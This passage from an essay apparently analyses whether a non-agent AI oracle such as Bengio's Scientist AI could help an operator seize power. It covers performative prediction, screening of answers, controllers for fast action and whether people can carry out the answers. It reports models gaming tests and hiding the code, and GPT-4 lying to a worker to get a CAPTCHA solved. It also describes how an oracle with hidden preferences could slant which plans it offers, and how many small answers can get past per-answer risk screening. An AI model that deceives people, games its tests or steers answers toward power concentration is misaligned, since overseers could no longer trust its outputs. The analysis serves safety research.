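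A perfectly calibrated predictor would avoid this by giving each of the 101 plans about a 1 per cent chance of success. Bengio and his co-authors expect Scientist AI to approach that ideal as it gets more computing power, and they suggest wider safety margins until then. But their theorem covers only errors that training produces, not deliberate attempts to find questions that exploit those errors.

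### Predictions that change what they predict

When people act on a forecast, they can make it true or false, an effect researchers call performative prediction. Suppose an oracle publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If the figure is below 50 per cent, depositors leave their money in and the real chance is 30 per cent. If it is 50 per cent or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the real chance is 99 per cent. Either 30 or 99 per cent would therefore be a correct forecast if the oracle published it.

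The forecast of 99 per cent scores better than the forecast of 30 per cent. A common penalty for forecasts is the squared error, which averages p × (1 − p) for a correct forecast p, or 0.21 at 30 per cent and 0.0099 at 99 per cent. Developers who rewarded the oracle only for the accuracy of its published forecasts would therefore be unintentionally training it to ruin the bank.

Bengio and his co-authors avoid this by never feeding the results of published forecasts back as a reward. They would ask the Predictor how likely the bank is to fail if a given figure comes out, and then look for a figure q that stays correct after its release:

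q = chance of failure, given that the oracle publishes q

When several figures qualify, a separate program chooses between them by written rules that people can audit. It might choose 30 per cent because that does less harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), a paper on oracles whose answers can be sets of values, points out that this moves the problem of several correct answers from the Predictor to the separate program. The person who writes the rules now makes the choice that decides whether the bank survives.

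Sometimes no figure stays correct once people respond to it. Suppose the dam is in worse condition and has a 20 per cent chance of failing if nobody drains the reservoir, but only a 1 per cent chance if the engineers do. An answer of 20 per cent would lead them to drain it, which cuts the risk to 1 per cent, while an answer of 1 per cent would lead them to leave it full, which keeps the risk at 20 per cent. Bengio and his co-authors would publish the figure that comes closest to being correct. Here that is 10 per cent, which is just enough to make the engineers drain the reservoir and is therefore nine points too high.

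The 2025 proposal includes an option that seems better for this case. The engineers can ask how likely the dam is to fail if nobody ever sees the answer. The true answer might be 20 per cent, and it would stay true even if they then drained the reservoir. Such questions are less useful to an operator planning against rivals, who needs to know what will happen after people act on the answers.

### A true answer can still be a plan

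If someone asks what plan would work, a true answer will include any deception or violence the plan requires. Bengio and his co-authors accept that such requests could bring back some of the dangers of agents. Their safeguards are to ask about a hypothetical world that the AI's output can't affect, and to have a second copy of the system check the answer for harm.

Asking for a plan also weakens the rule that each question has only one correct answer. "How likely is this plan to work?" has one, but "Name a plan that would work" may have thousands. A system with a hidden preference could choose the plan that suited it from several equally good ones and still tell the truth. The operator can avoid this by proposing the plans and asking only for probabilities, as in Karnofsky's two-line program, but then has to find good plans some other way. In LawZero's design, a separate component can propose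 them, so LawZero has to show that this component has no preferences either.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers can get a system without preferences just by wanting one. They argue in "Aren't AIs just tools?", from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, that developers grow AIs instead of designing them, and get whatever behaviour the training rewards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote programs that only returned the values a test expected, and users reported that it hid this code in other files. GPT-4 told a worker it had a vision impairment so that he would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Nobody had asked either model to deceive anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect more of this as developers train AIs on longer tasks that require more initiative.

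Bengio largely agrees with them about such models. Training that rewards programs for passing tests will sometimes reward cheating, so he wants to train for something else. These cases support his account of where unwanted goals come from, and they don't show that a network trained for truth would develop such goals.

But Scientist AI would also be a neural network that nobody designed by hand. The 2026 paper requires it to explain itself in plain statements, though it concedes that the system could still hold beliefs that words can't express, or contain a hidden process that steered its answers. The paper argues that such a process would have to cause a rare pattern of errors, so its reply to this objection depends on whether R is really small. The paper also says the Predictor shouldn't start from an existing language model. The safety checks LawZero plans for the near term do start from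 one, and may inherit its tendencies.

### The operator's goals

Even if the whole argument is sound, it limits takeover only by the AI, not by its operator. An honest oracle is more useful to a would-be dictator than one that slants its answers, because he can rely on it. Bengio told Wiblin that his guarantee covers only what an AI does "of its own accord". Bengio now thinks that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent such a loss of control.

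The 2025 paper proposes using a second copy of Scientist AI to screen what users ask. The copy would estimate whether a question or its answer posed an unacceptable risk, and withhold the answer if it did. It would screen for requests for weapons and propaganda, and for attempts to turn the system into an agent. The makers would also need to control who could use the system.

Screening answers one at a time may not stop an operator who asks many questions. Suppose the system withholds any answer that would raise the odds of a takeover by more than 1 per cent. An operator who gets 1,000 answers that each raise the odds by 1 per cent multiplies the odds by 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000, which turns one in a million into about one in 48. At 95 questions a day, this takes 11 working days. The 2026 paper notes that acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk, and suggests dividing a fixed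 allowance of risk among them.

People also have to decide which harms the system should screen for. One example in the 2026 paper is a concentration of economic, computing or political resources in a single actor, who may not be the AI. An oracle that screened for this harm could refuse to help a company dominate the world, as long as the company couldn't change the screening rule. A government that trained its own oracle could leave the rule out.

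Bengio and his co-authors therefore say that "none of these risks can be mitigated by technical solutions alone", and call for legislation, regulation and international treaties. In the interview, Bengio described a simple treaty that a group of democracies might sign first. Members would promise to develop advanced AI safely, to share its benefits, and not to use it to dominate other countries economically, politically or militarily. A country could break the promise not to dominate others using a Scientist AI that worked exactly as he intends, so the other members would have to monitor how it used the answers as well as how it trained the system.

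## Can fast action be left to a simple controller?

An operator can have the oracle write a controller before fast events begin, then switch it on when they do. A controller is a program or device that runs a closed loop by a fixed rule. For example, a government buying up a metal could ask on Monday for a program that accepts or refuses offers by the minute, instead of asking which mines to telephone on Wednesday. If controllers can handle the fast parts of gaining power, people's slowness handicaps the operator much less than Gwern's argument implies. But if those parts need fresh thought, the operator needs something that can think while events are under way, which is close to needing an agent.

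### Balancing a pole

Take a pole one metre long, with all its weight at the top, standing on a small cart. If the pole leans a little, gravity tips it further, and the further it leans the harder gravity pulls. While the lean is small, an error in the pole's balance (how far it leans, combined with how fast it is tipping) grows like this:

error after t seconds = error now × e^(√(g/l) × t)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and l is the length of the pole. For a one-metre pole, √(g/l) is about 3.1 per second, so the error doubles every 0.22 seconds.

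| Delay before a correction | Error multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | 1.03 |
| 0.2 seconds | 1.9 |
| 1 second | 23 |
| 1 minute | e^188, a number with 82 digits |

The last figure means that the pole has fallen. People react in about a fifth of a second, which is fast enough to balance a broom on one hand. An operator who needs five minutes to read and carry out each of an oracle's answers cannot do this, however good the answers are.

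This isn't because text carries too little information. Control theorists have worked out how much information a controller needs to keep an unstable system steady, and they call the result the data-rate theorem. For simple systems, according to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), the minimum depends only on how fast the errors grow. For the pole it is

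minimum data rate = 3.1 / ln 2 ≈ 4.5 bits per second

The error doubles about 4.5 times a second, and after each doubling the controller needs one more bit to know the pole's position as precisely as before. Ordinary text uses eight bits a letter, so even a slow typist could send enough bits. But *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) derives a bound of this kind for messages that arrive instantly. Delays can only raise the required bit rate, and no rate is enough if the first letter arrives after the pole has fallen.

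The cart doesn't have to wait for messages if somebody gives it a rule:

cart's acceleration = 20 × lean + 6 × tipping speed

The lean is measured in radians and the tipping speed in radians per second. The cart accelerates in the direction of the lean. If the top of the pole is a centimetre off, the cart accelerates at 0.2 metres per second squared, about twice what it takes to stop the lean from growing. The second term slows the pole as it comes upright, so it doesn't fall the other way. Two further terms, for the cart's position and speed, would keep the cart from rolling off the table. If a cheap chip applies the rule a hundred times a second, an error grows by only 3 per cent between readings.

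An oracle could take a week to choose the numbers 20 and 6, and the rule would work just as well. The rule also balances a half-metre pole or a two-metre one, so like a chess teacher's advice, it covers situations its author never listed. However, it doesn't account for a person who wants the pole to fall and waits until the cart reaches the edge of the table to push it.

### Slow planning and fast reflexes

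Mountain bikers on a rough trail have to plan for bends while absorbing bumps. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019) simulated this task with a computer game in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*. Four people used a steering wheel to keep a cursor on a winding trail that scrolled down a screen. In some runs, a motor jerked the wheel for half a second at a time to mimic bumps. When players faced bumps and bends together, their errors were roughly the sum of their errors with bumps alone and with bends alone. This suggests that one layer of the nervous system handles bumps and another handles bends, with little interference between them.

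The players then had to cope with a wheel that took effect up to 0.4 seconds late, or that moved the cursor only in coarse steps. In other runs they saw up to 0.8 seconds more of the trail ahead. The results roughly followed a formula for the smallest error a controller can guarantee, as a multiple of the size of the disturbance:

smallest guaranteed error = max(0, delay − warning) + 1/(2^R − 1)

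Delay and warning are measured in time steps, and R is the number of bits the controller can use in each step. In the first term, warning cancels delay. If a rider sees a bend a second ahead and needs half a second to plan for it, the planning delay does no harm, so the planning layer can be slow and precise. The rider gets no warning of a bump, so the reflex has to be quick even if it is crude.

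You can notice the two layers in your own eyes. If you keep your head still and move your hand from side to side, the hand blurs at one or two cycles a second, but if you shake your head instead, the hand stays sharp up to about 20 cycles a second. The reflex that steadies the eyes takes about 10 milliseconds, while following a moving object takes about 100.

In their mathematical model, Nakahira and colleagues found that a fast, crude layer and a slow, precise one do better together than two identical layers that compromise between speed and precision. They didn't test people with one layer missing, so they predicted this advantage but didn't measure it. The point about warning matters more for an oracle, because an operator who takes a day to act on an answer loses nothing if the event was visible two days ahead.

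Engineers now build many robots with a slow system and a fast one, a pairing that *UniFS* (2026) calls the mainstream solution for real-time control. Typically a large model that understands images and language plans one to five times a second, and a small one controls the motors 20 to 50 times a second. The two parts run at 10 and 50 times a second in *LeVERB* (2025), a humanoid robot, and at about 10 and 20 in *NebulaVLA* (2026), a robot arm's controller. In *Ultra Instinct*, Eric Jang of the robot maker 1X argues that every decision has a natural speed, from choosing a project at work to swerving a car. He estimates that chat models respond once or twice a second, while people decide where to put their hands and feet about ten times a second.

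These robots show that one part can understand the task while another moves the motors, but not that the second can work for long without the first. A person who takes five minutes over each of an oracle's answers is 300 to 1,500 times slower than the planners that *UniFS* describes, and even in those systems a large difference in speed leaves the fast part working from outdated instructions. *ZimaBlue* (2026) describes one remedy, in which the planner looks further ahead and the fast part corrects the old plan using current observations.

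Racing drones and driverless cars go longer without advice. In 2023 Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its makers had trained its controller beforehand, mostly in simulation, and it received no advice during a race. But its makers knew where every gate on the course was. Waymo's driverless cars meet more surprises. When a car's software can't interpret a scene, it can send remote staff a question, such as which lane is open, but it keeps control of the steering and brakes while it waits.

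### Language models against the clock

Researchers can measure how thinking time affects a language model's performance by giving it the same game twice, once with the game paused whenever the model thinks and once with the game running. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Realtime-Bench* with 50 games and web tasks, such as steering a snake towards apples or winning an auction before it closes. Claude Opus 5 completed 70 per cent of them with the clock paused and 14 per cent with it running. The best of 12 models completed 44 per cent with the clock running. In a board game that allowed ten seconds for each move, Gemini 3.8 Flash kept rechecking coordinates and took 12.5 seconds over its first move. With the clock paused, thinking harder helped all six models on which Tang and colleagues tested it. With the clock running, it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 16 per cent to 8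 per cent.

Twenty-seven people tried the same tasks and completed 72 per cent of the games, compared with 32 per cent for the best model. They completed only 7 per cent of the web tasks, compared with 52 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, probably because they were still working out unfamiliar rules when time ran out. So we can't tell from a deadline alone whether a task needs quick reactions or quick understanding.

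The oracle's operator could respond by having the model write a controller. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested almost exactly this by having OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol play 120 browser games in real time. In one set-up, an existing system called VISTA, the model chose a single action per call, and a call typically took about six seconds. In the other, it could also write a short program that read the screen and acted every 0.4 seconds without calling the model again. The model won 69 per cent of the time with such programs and 38 per cent with VISTA. In the 40 games that punish a player for doing nothing, it won 62.5 per cent of the time with programs and 16.7 per cent with VISTA.

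One of these games is a space shooter, *Radius Raid*. With VISTA, the model lost 12 times because enemies wore down its ship while it was thinking. With AutoPILOT, it wrote a program that found the ship and the enemies by their colours, aimed at the nearest enemy and circled the arena. The program took 58 of the 59 actions, and the model won in just over a minute after three calls.

Slow thinking did little harm once the model could write a program to play the game. Zhao and colleagues simulated different writing speeds in the 80 games that keep moving while the model thinks. The model won 64 per cent at 200 tokens (pieces of words) a second and still won 55 per cent at 10 tokens a second, because a finished program plays at full speed however long it took to write. This is the best evidence that an oracle's operator can leave fast action to a controller.

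But the model rarely succeeded on its first try. Without a restart, it won only 11.7 per cent of the games that punish inaction, barely more than the 8.3 per cent it won with VISTA. With up to 20 restarts it won 54 per cent, because it could see how a program had failed and write a better one. An operator with a good simulation can work through those failures in private, but a government can't start again once it has issued an ultimatum.

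The games may also have been unusually predictable. When Zhao and colleagues stopped the programs from reading the screen while they ran, so that the programs could only follow a timed plan, the model still won 78 of the 120 games. The full system won 83 in a matching run, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of the gain also came from something other than speed. AutoPILOT beat VISTA by 73 per cent to 56 even with the clock paused, because the model had only 100 calls in each game and a program can take many actions per call.

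A slow model can also coach a fast one. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, a model that picks an action from a list in about half a second. GPT-6.1 Sol did better in five of six types of game when the clock was paused. With the clock running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100, while Jev averaged 13.5. GPT-6.1 Sol then studied Jev's failures between games and wrote it instructions, such as to release the jump button before jumping again. After two rounds of coaching, Jev averaged 24.2 without any help during play.

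In the first round, instructions based only on recordings of lost games left Jev's score at 13.1. The score rose to 19.4 when GPT-6.1 Sol could also try other moves in paused copies of the games and Jev could test draft instructions at full speed. Pan and colleagues point out that this kind of rehearsal may be impossible for events in the physical world, or for ones that can't be undone.

An earlier test showed a limit to what a model could put into a program. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek's R1 model to write code to play three games. The code helped in *Freeway*, where the player crosses lanes of cars that move at constant speeds. It did worse than plans R1 made directly in *Snake*, where the player has to search ahead to avoid a trap, and in *Overcooked*, where the player has to guess what a partner is about to do.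 Newer models can write more capable programs. For one puzzle in the AutoPILOT tests, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a program that searched a model of the room and found a 25-move solution. But the room stayed still during the search, while a partner or an opponent would keep acting.

Wen and colleagues got better results by running two models at once. R1 planned without interruption, while the quicker DeepSeek V3 read R1's unfinished reasoning and chose an action before each deadline. They call this design AgileThinker. In one test each step of the game lasted six minutes of real time, and the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

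| | *Freeway* | *Snake* | *Overcooked* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick model alone | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Planner alone | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Even with six minutes for each move, a long time in a video game, R1 was often late. The design needs a planner that keeps thinking during the game and a second model that can understand the planner, so an oracle that only gave an answer beforehand would not be enough.

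Models struggle with fast action partly because most training tasks pause until the model answers. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model on games that kept moving, slowly at first and then faster. They tested it on a version of *Frogger* in which a frog has to cross a road and come back. At the highest speed, the traffic moved after every 50 tokens of thought, and the model won 69 per cent of its games. The same model trained only on paused games won none. Other small, fast models also lose little when the clock runs. The six in *S1Arena-MM* (2026), which take between 0.4 and 1.1 seconds per decision, lost at most seven points of progress out of 100, and one gained three. However, they had made only 30 to 41 points of progress with the clock paused. Larger models also face obstacles besides speed. In *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026),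 GPT-6 Luna solved only 30 per cent of the real-time tasks even when the tasks paused for it to respond.

### What a controller can't cover

An oracle can supply the controller if someone can describe in advance the situations the controller will face, well enough for a fixed rule to handle them. Otherwise, whether an oracle will suffice depends on the operator having enough warning to ask another question, read the answer and act on it.

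| | Warning longer than the operator's cycle | Warning shorter than the operator's cycle |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers the event | The controller responds | The controller responds |
| The rule doesn't cover it | The operator asks the oracle again | Only something that thinks on the spot can respond |

The operator can sometimes gain time by giving the controller a safe way to stop. The AutoPILOT programs could hand the game back to the model when they encountered a situation they weren't written for. A driverless car can pull over, and a chemical plant can shut down. Once the situation has stopped getting worse, it doesn't matter much if the next answer takes a day. Stopping works badly against an opponent, who can use the delay to attack, as when a ship in a shooting game gets shot while waiting for advice.

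An opponent also has a reason to look for gaps in the rule. Suppose the government's buying program accepts any offer up to 5 per cent above Monday's price and stops once it has spent $20 million. The program can easily keep up with prices that change every minute, but a rival who works out the rule can push the price up by 5 per cent and sell its spare metal to the government, which would overpay by about $1 million. The spending limit keeps the loss small, but the government then can't buy more until an official gets a new rule from the oracle.

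If the rival needs a week to find each weakness and the government needs a day to repair it, the government stays ahead most of the time. If the rival's agent finds a new weakness every few minutes, the government is nearly always running a rule that the agent has already beaten. A controller may therefore be good enough against people but useless against an agent. The controller also has a better chance if slow thinking delays the other side's actions. *OmniGameArena* (2026) counted models' thinking time against the game clock in two-player matches. This cut each player's actions from 42 to about 18 per game, and many matches ended in low-scoring draws.

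The enemies in the browser games don't study the player's program between rounds, but a would-be world power would have to expect its rivals to do so. We can therefore learn little from the games about such rivals. Whether they could exploit what they learned before the operator changed the rule depends on the route to power. The danger is probably greatest in combat and cyber operations.

### Is the controller an agent?

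The rule that balances the pole observes and acts, as an agent does, but it doesn't choose, because whoever picked the numbers 20 and 6 made all the choices in advance. If an oracle writes the rule and an operator installs it, the operator has something like a thermostat, and any advantage the rule brings comes from the oracle's answer.

A simple controller follows a fixed rule, but so does a language model once its training is over, though its rule contains billions of numbers. A more useful test for telling an agent from a controller is whether the device works out for itself what to do in a situation that nobody prepared it for. The *Radius Raid* program fails this test, since it would go on aiming at the nearest enemy even if the game began to reward something else. The small *Frogger* model passes to some extent, because it evaluates each new arrangement of traffic before moving and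 could win a version of the game that it hadn't trained on. Swift's controller is harder to classify, because it responded to positions and speeds that nobody had listed individually but could only fly a course.

The puzzle program shows that there is no sharp line. It chose in the full sense, because it compared sequences of moves by where they led, but its only options were moves in one room. For a takeover, a program's range of options matters at least as much as whether it chooses, since a program that can only move boxes won't deceive anyone, even if it searches.

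At the other end, an oracle might advise the operator to run a language model that watches events and decides what to do. That program would be an agent under any reasonable definition, even if the code connecting the model to the world were only ten lines long. The oracle's answer would be Soares's third kind of output, a plan that contains a real-time reasoner, so a win using that plan would count as a win with an agent.

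The difference also affects what the operator can check. An engineer can read the pole's rule in a minute and the *Radius Raid* program in perhaps ten, and can see that the first only balances and the second only shoots. Nobody can read a neural network like this, so the engineer has to test it and hope that the tests resemble real use. An operator who wants to avoid agents therefore has a reason to ask the oracle for short rules, even where a trained network would react better.

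## Can people carry out the answers?

Most of an oracle's answers have an effect only if people carry them out. A control program can steer a drone or bid in an auction, but somebody has to build the drone and pay for what the program buys. The people involved may lack the necessary skill, take too long, make mistakes or refuse. An operator with agents also needs people for physical work such as welding, but usually fewer of them.

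### Beginners and professionals

Laboratory work is a good test of skill, because a person can read correct instructions and still ruin the experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They had eight weeks to work alone towards set goals in a fully equipped laboratory, with no instructions on how to reach them. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading language models of the time as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The main outcome was how many people in each group finished a sequence of three tasks.

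Four of the 77 people with models finished (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Nine successes are too few to show which group was better. Experts and superforecasters had predicted 27 per cent with models and 12 per cent without, so the tasks were much harder for both groups than expected. The researchers calculated that a trial with so few successes had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled results from all five tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have helped modestly or not at all, but they probably didn't triple the chance of success.

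People with models did get further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at one task, growing cells, about six days sooner. Some of their failures came from the models' answers, which often recommended the wrong materials for another task. A better oracle would fix that, but it might not fix the rest as easily. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, ahead of any single model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners learn handling skills better from a demonstration than from text, and that they can't always recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question.

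Beginners gain much more when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The two trials set different tasks, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the physical work. But the difference fits the idea that an answer helps someone less when they have to carry it out physically and have never done anything similar.

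Trained people can get much more out of a model's advice. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard method for copying DNA. Scientists at a partner company carried out the proposals, uploaded the results and asked for more. They worded their requests the same way throughout and otherwise only answered clarifying questions. The final method produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard one from the same amount of material.

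The scientists tested GPT-5's suggestions themselves and reported the results back to it, with each cycle taking one or two days. But most of the gain didn't depend on this feedback. Over five rounds of feedback, GPT-5 improved one stage of the method 2.6-fold. For the other stage, it made 13 suggestions at once, and the best of them gave a 36-fold improvement. For that, the scientists needed only one answer and the skill to test all 13 suggestions. This was a favourable case, with a harmless system, quick results and a clear measure of success, and OpenAI says the improvements are specific to its set-up.

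Someone trying to dominate the world would be more like the company than the undergraduates. The trial gave people 39 four-hour sessions, or about a month of full-time work, and nobody expects to train a laboratory technician in a month. It is therefore some evidence about a lone beginner with an oracle, who, unlike the participants, would also have to find materials and set up a laboratory. A government already employs thousands of people with the relevant training, so skill would limit it mainly when the oracle recommends something so new that nobody has practised it.

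Robots may also replace some of the people who carry out the answers. OpenAI's partners built one that follows laboratory instructions written in plain English. When it tested one of GPT-5's proposals, it measured a 2.13-fold improvement, compared with the 2.39-fold improvement people had measured, but it produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies. Such a robot would be as useful to an oracle's operator as to an agent's, since someone only has to give it the written instructions.

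### What a few answers are worth

Chess lets us measure how much a player gains from each answer. A beginner probably couldn't beat Magnus Carlsen with a book of prepared moves, but could easily do so by asking a chess engine before every move. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, studied players who get help only a few times in a game. He had two copies of the engine Stockfish play each other at a level a little above that of a human beginner. A third copy, stronger than the world champion, watched and could choose White's move a fixed number of times. White scored 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw, and each average below comes from a million games.

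| Hints per game | Random moments | Well-chosen moments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.91 |

With one or two hints to give, the helper estimated at every turn how much a hint now would raise White's final score, given that White would go back to playing weakly afterwards, and how much White could expect to gain if the helper saved the hint for later. It gave the hint when the first estimate was high enough compared with the second. For three or four hints, Keren used a simpler rule, under which the helper gave a hint whenever the strong move was better than the weak one by at least a set amount.

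One well-timed hint helped White more than five random ones, which brought White only to 0.585. This is encouraging for an operator who can ask few questions, but an oracle answers only when asked. The operator has to notice when to ask, and a weak player about to blunder usually thinks the position is ordinary. One remedy is a program that sends every position to the oracle and alerts the operator only when the answer matters, so the operator handles one or two moves instead of forty. This works well for chess, where a program can read the whole board, but much less well for a negotiation, where much of the relevant information is in other people's heads.

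Keren expects people to gain less than his engines did, perhaps reaching 0.63 with one good hint, because they are worse at keeping an advantage. In positions at move 30 that should have led to an average of 0.75, his weak engine averaged 0.81, while people with about the same rating averaged 0.64. Also, the best move may be best only if the player follows it with several more that are just as hard to find. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that, for reasons like this, engine evaluations often have limited practical value for people. An operator can partly avoid the problem by telling the oracle who will carry out the plan and asking for a plan that still works if they carry it out badly.

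Hints also take time to use. In a one-minute game, a player has 60 seconds for all their moves, or 1.5 seconds per move if the game lasts 40 moves. If it takes six seconds to describe the position and read the answer, one hint uses the time for four moves. A correspondence player has days for each move and can ask for hints without running short of time.

In a one-minute chess game, players would often fail to benefit from a hint even if it arrived instantly. *How Opening Advantages Translate into Results in Online Games*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, covers 3,000 games for each combination of speed and playing strength. Among the weakest players in the sample, those who were six pawns ahead after ten moves of a one-minute game scored only about 60 per cent. A single hint would rarely gain that much, since six pawns are worth more than a rook. These players did better with the same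 lead in slower games, even with only two or three minutes per side. The strongest players kept big advantages about as well in one-minute games as in three- or five-minute games, so practice can make up for some of the missing time.

Practice also seems to help people judge when a question is worth asking. *Position vs Time*, another Lichess post, summarises a 2025 study by Russek and colleagues of 12.5 million games. They estimated how much thinking could help in a position by comparing an engine's initial evaluation with its evaluation after a deep search. Players spent longer on positions where the two differed more, and better players matched their time to this difference more closely. Thinking was also worth more in slower games. The study was about players' own thinking, but people who can tell which positions need more thought can probably also tell when to ask a question.

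### When people start to get in the way

Once a machine is much better than the person using it, the person's own ideas can make the result worse. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes this happening in "advanced chess", where people play with an engine's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, players left most of the work to the engine and chose between its suggestions. From about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, decided more and more games.

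Human–engine teams were still doing well in the middle of that period. Eight large tournaments between 2005 and 2008 allowed any mixture of people and computers, and teams outperformed both the best people and the best machines, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024). *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* checked the teams' moves with a newer engine and got a less clear result. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the newer engine's choices, but their average error per move was slightly higher than that of the computers of those years.

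Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, thinks people can still add something to the game, even though its rules allow engines. He had two servers that together examined nearly 100 million positions a second. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023), he describes a bishop move from 2017 that engines rejected for days because it seemed to lose a piece. Their analysis showed that the move won only after he made them start from a position several moves later. He says a person can tell the engine where to look.

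His own championship suggests that this now makes little difference. In more than two years of play, Edwards won two games and drew fourteen. According to The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one win came from an opponent's apparent slip in entering a move, and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Excluding that player, only four of the remaining 120 games in the table Edwards published had a winner, including the one with the slip. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, also from 2023, he says that his bishop move predates the newest engines and that strong events now regularly end without a win.

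In the forum discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*, one participant suggested a direct test: have a novice run an untouched engine against Edwards's whole set-up. The same participant pointed out that draws alone don't prove people useless. Two excellent players can draw because both use their machines well.

For an oracle's operator, whether people can pass the answers on intact matters more than whether they improve them. In correspondence chess they nearly always can. If those 120 games averaged 40 moves a side, the players entered 9,600 moves, and we know of one that somebody probably entered by mistake. At that rate, a plan with 50 steps would very likely be carried out without such a mistake, but a plan with 10,000 would contain about one. Unlike a chess player, who can't take a move back, a ministry can often correct a wrong order before it does much harm.

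### An answer for a whole staff

An armed force has to turn an answer into orders for many people, whereas in chess one person reads the answer and makes the move. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), of software that proposes options to the staff who direct aircraft in battle. Breaking Defense reported that in the first trial, staff with the software produced three times as many valid solutions as before, and that the software made errors about as often as people did.

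In the second trial, staff had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Without software, they took about 16 minutes to produce three options, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. But not all of the software's options would have worked, Major General Robert Claude told reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, so it takes an expert to catch them. The official account, U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, says the software was as accurate as people overall, but that in one case only 70 per cent of recommendations were valid. Developers had spent only two weeks on the tools, and a single adjustment would have raised that figure above 90 per cent.

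Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who needed a minute to check each solution would take more than 100 hours to check one tool's output. But a commander needs only one good option for each problem. Even if 30 per cent of the options are bad, three chosen at random will all be bad less than 3 per cent of the time, provided that their faults are unrelated. The officer could therefore spend three minutes checking three options for each problem and ignore the rest. This would fail if, for example, the software had misunderstood the weather and made the same mistake in every option.

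The third trial, in September 2025, set harder problems, such as protecting a drifting warship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce their options, and 48 per cent of these were valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were valid. These results overstate the software's advantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the problems were deliberately outside the staff's normal training. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The developers of the best tool had also reformatted all the briefing documents so that the tool could read them.

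Breaking Defense reports that producing options is one of 13 steps in making a plan that a force can carry out. If all the steps took equally long, Amdahl's law implies that doing one of them instantly would speed up planning by only about 8 per cent. Software could also help with the other 12, but people would still take as long as usual to load the weapons and fly the aircraft.

Getting the software into service can take longer than any of this. The trials used unclassified stand-ins for real data because certifying new software for classified networks might take months. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later trial of government-owned software for plugging in different companies' tools, meant partly to speed up the move to classified networks. A less careful operator could save those months by skipping certification, at the risk of letting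 an enemy read the plans.

The 2025 trials suggest that a staff can use a machine's answers several times an hour, well within an operator's 95 turns a day. The Air Force judged the options as plans, so the trials don't show how well those options would have worked against an enemy.

### People who refuse or talk

All these people wanted the work to succeed. A plan to dominate the world would need many people who either agree with it or don't know what they are working on. Some might refuse to do their part, which is manageable if others can replace them. If one worker in a hundred quits, the operator can hire one per cent more. A worker who tells a newspaper or a foreign government about the plan does much more damage, because one leak can be enough to unite everyone else against the operator.

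Suppose each person who understands the plan has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, independently of the others. The chance that it stays secret among n people is then

chance of secrecy = 0.99^n

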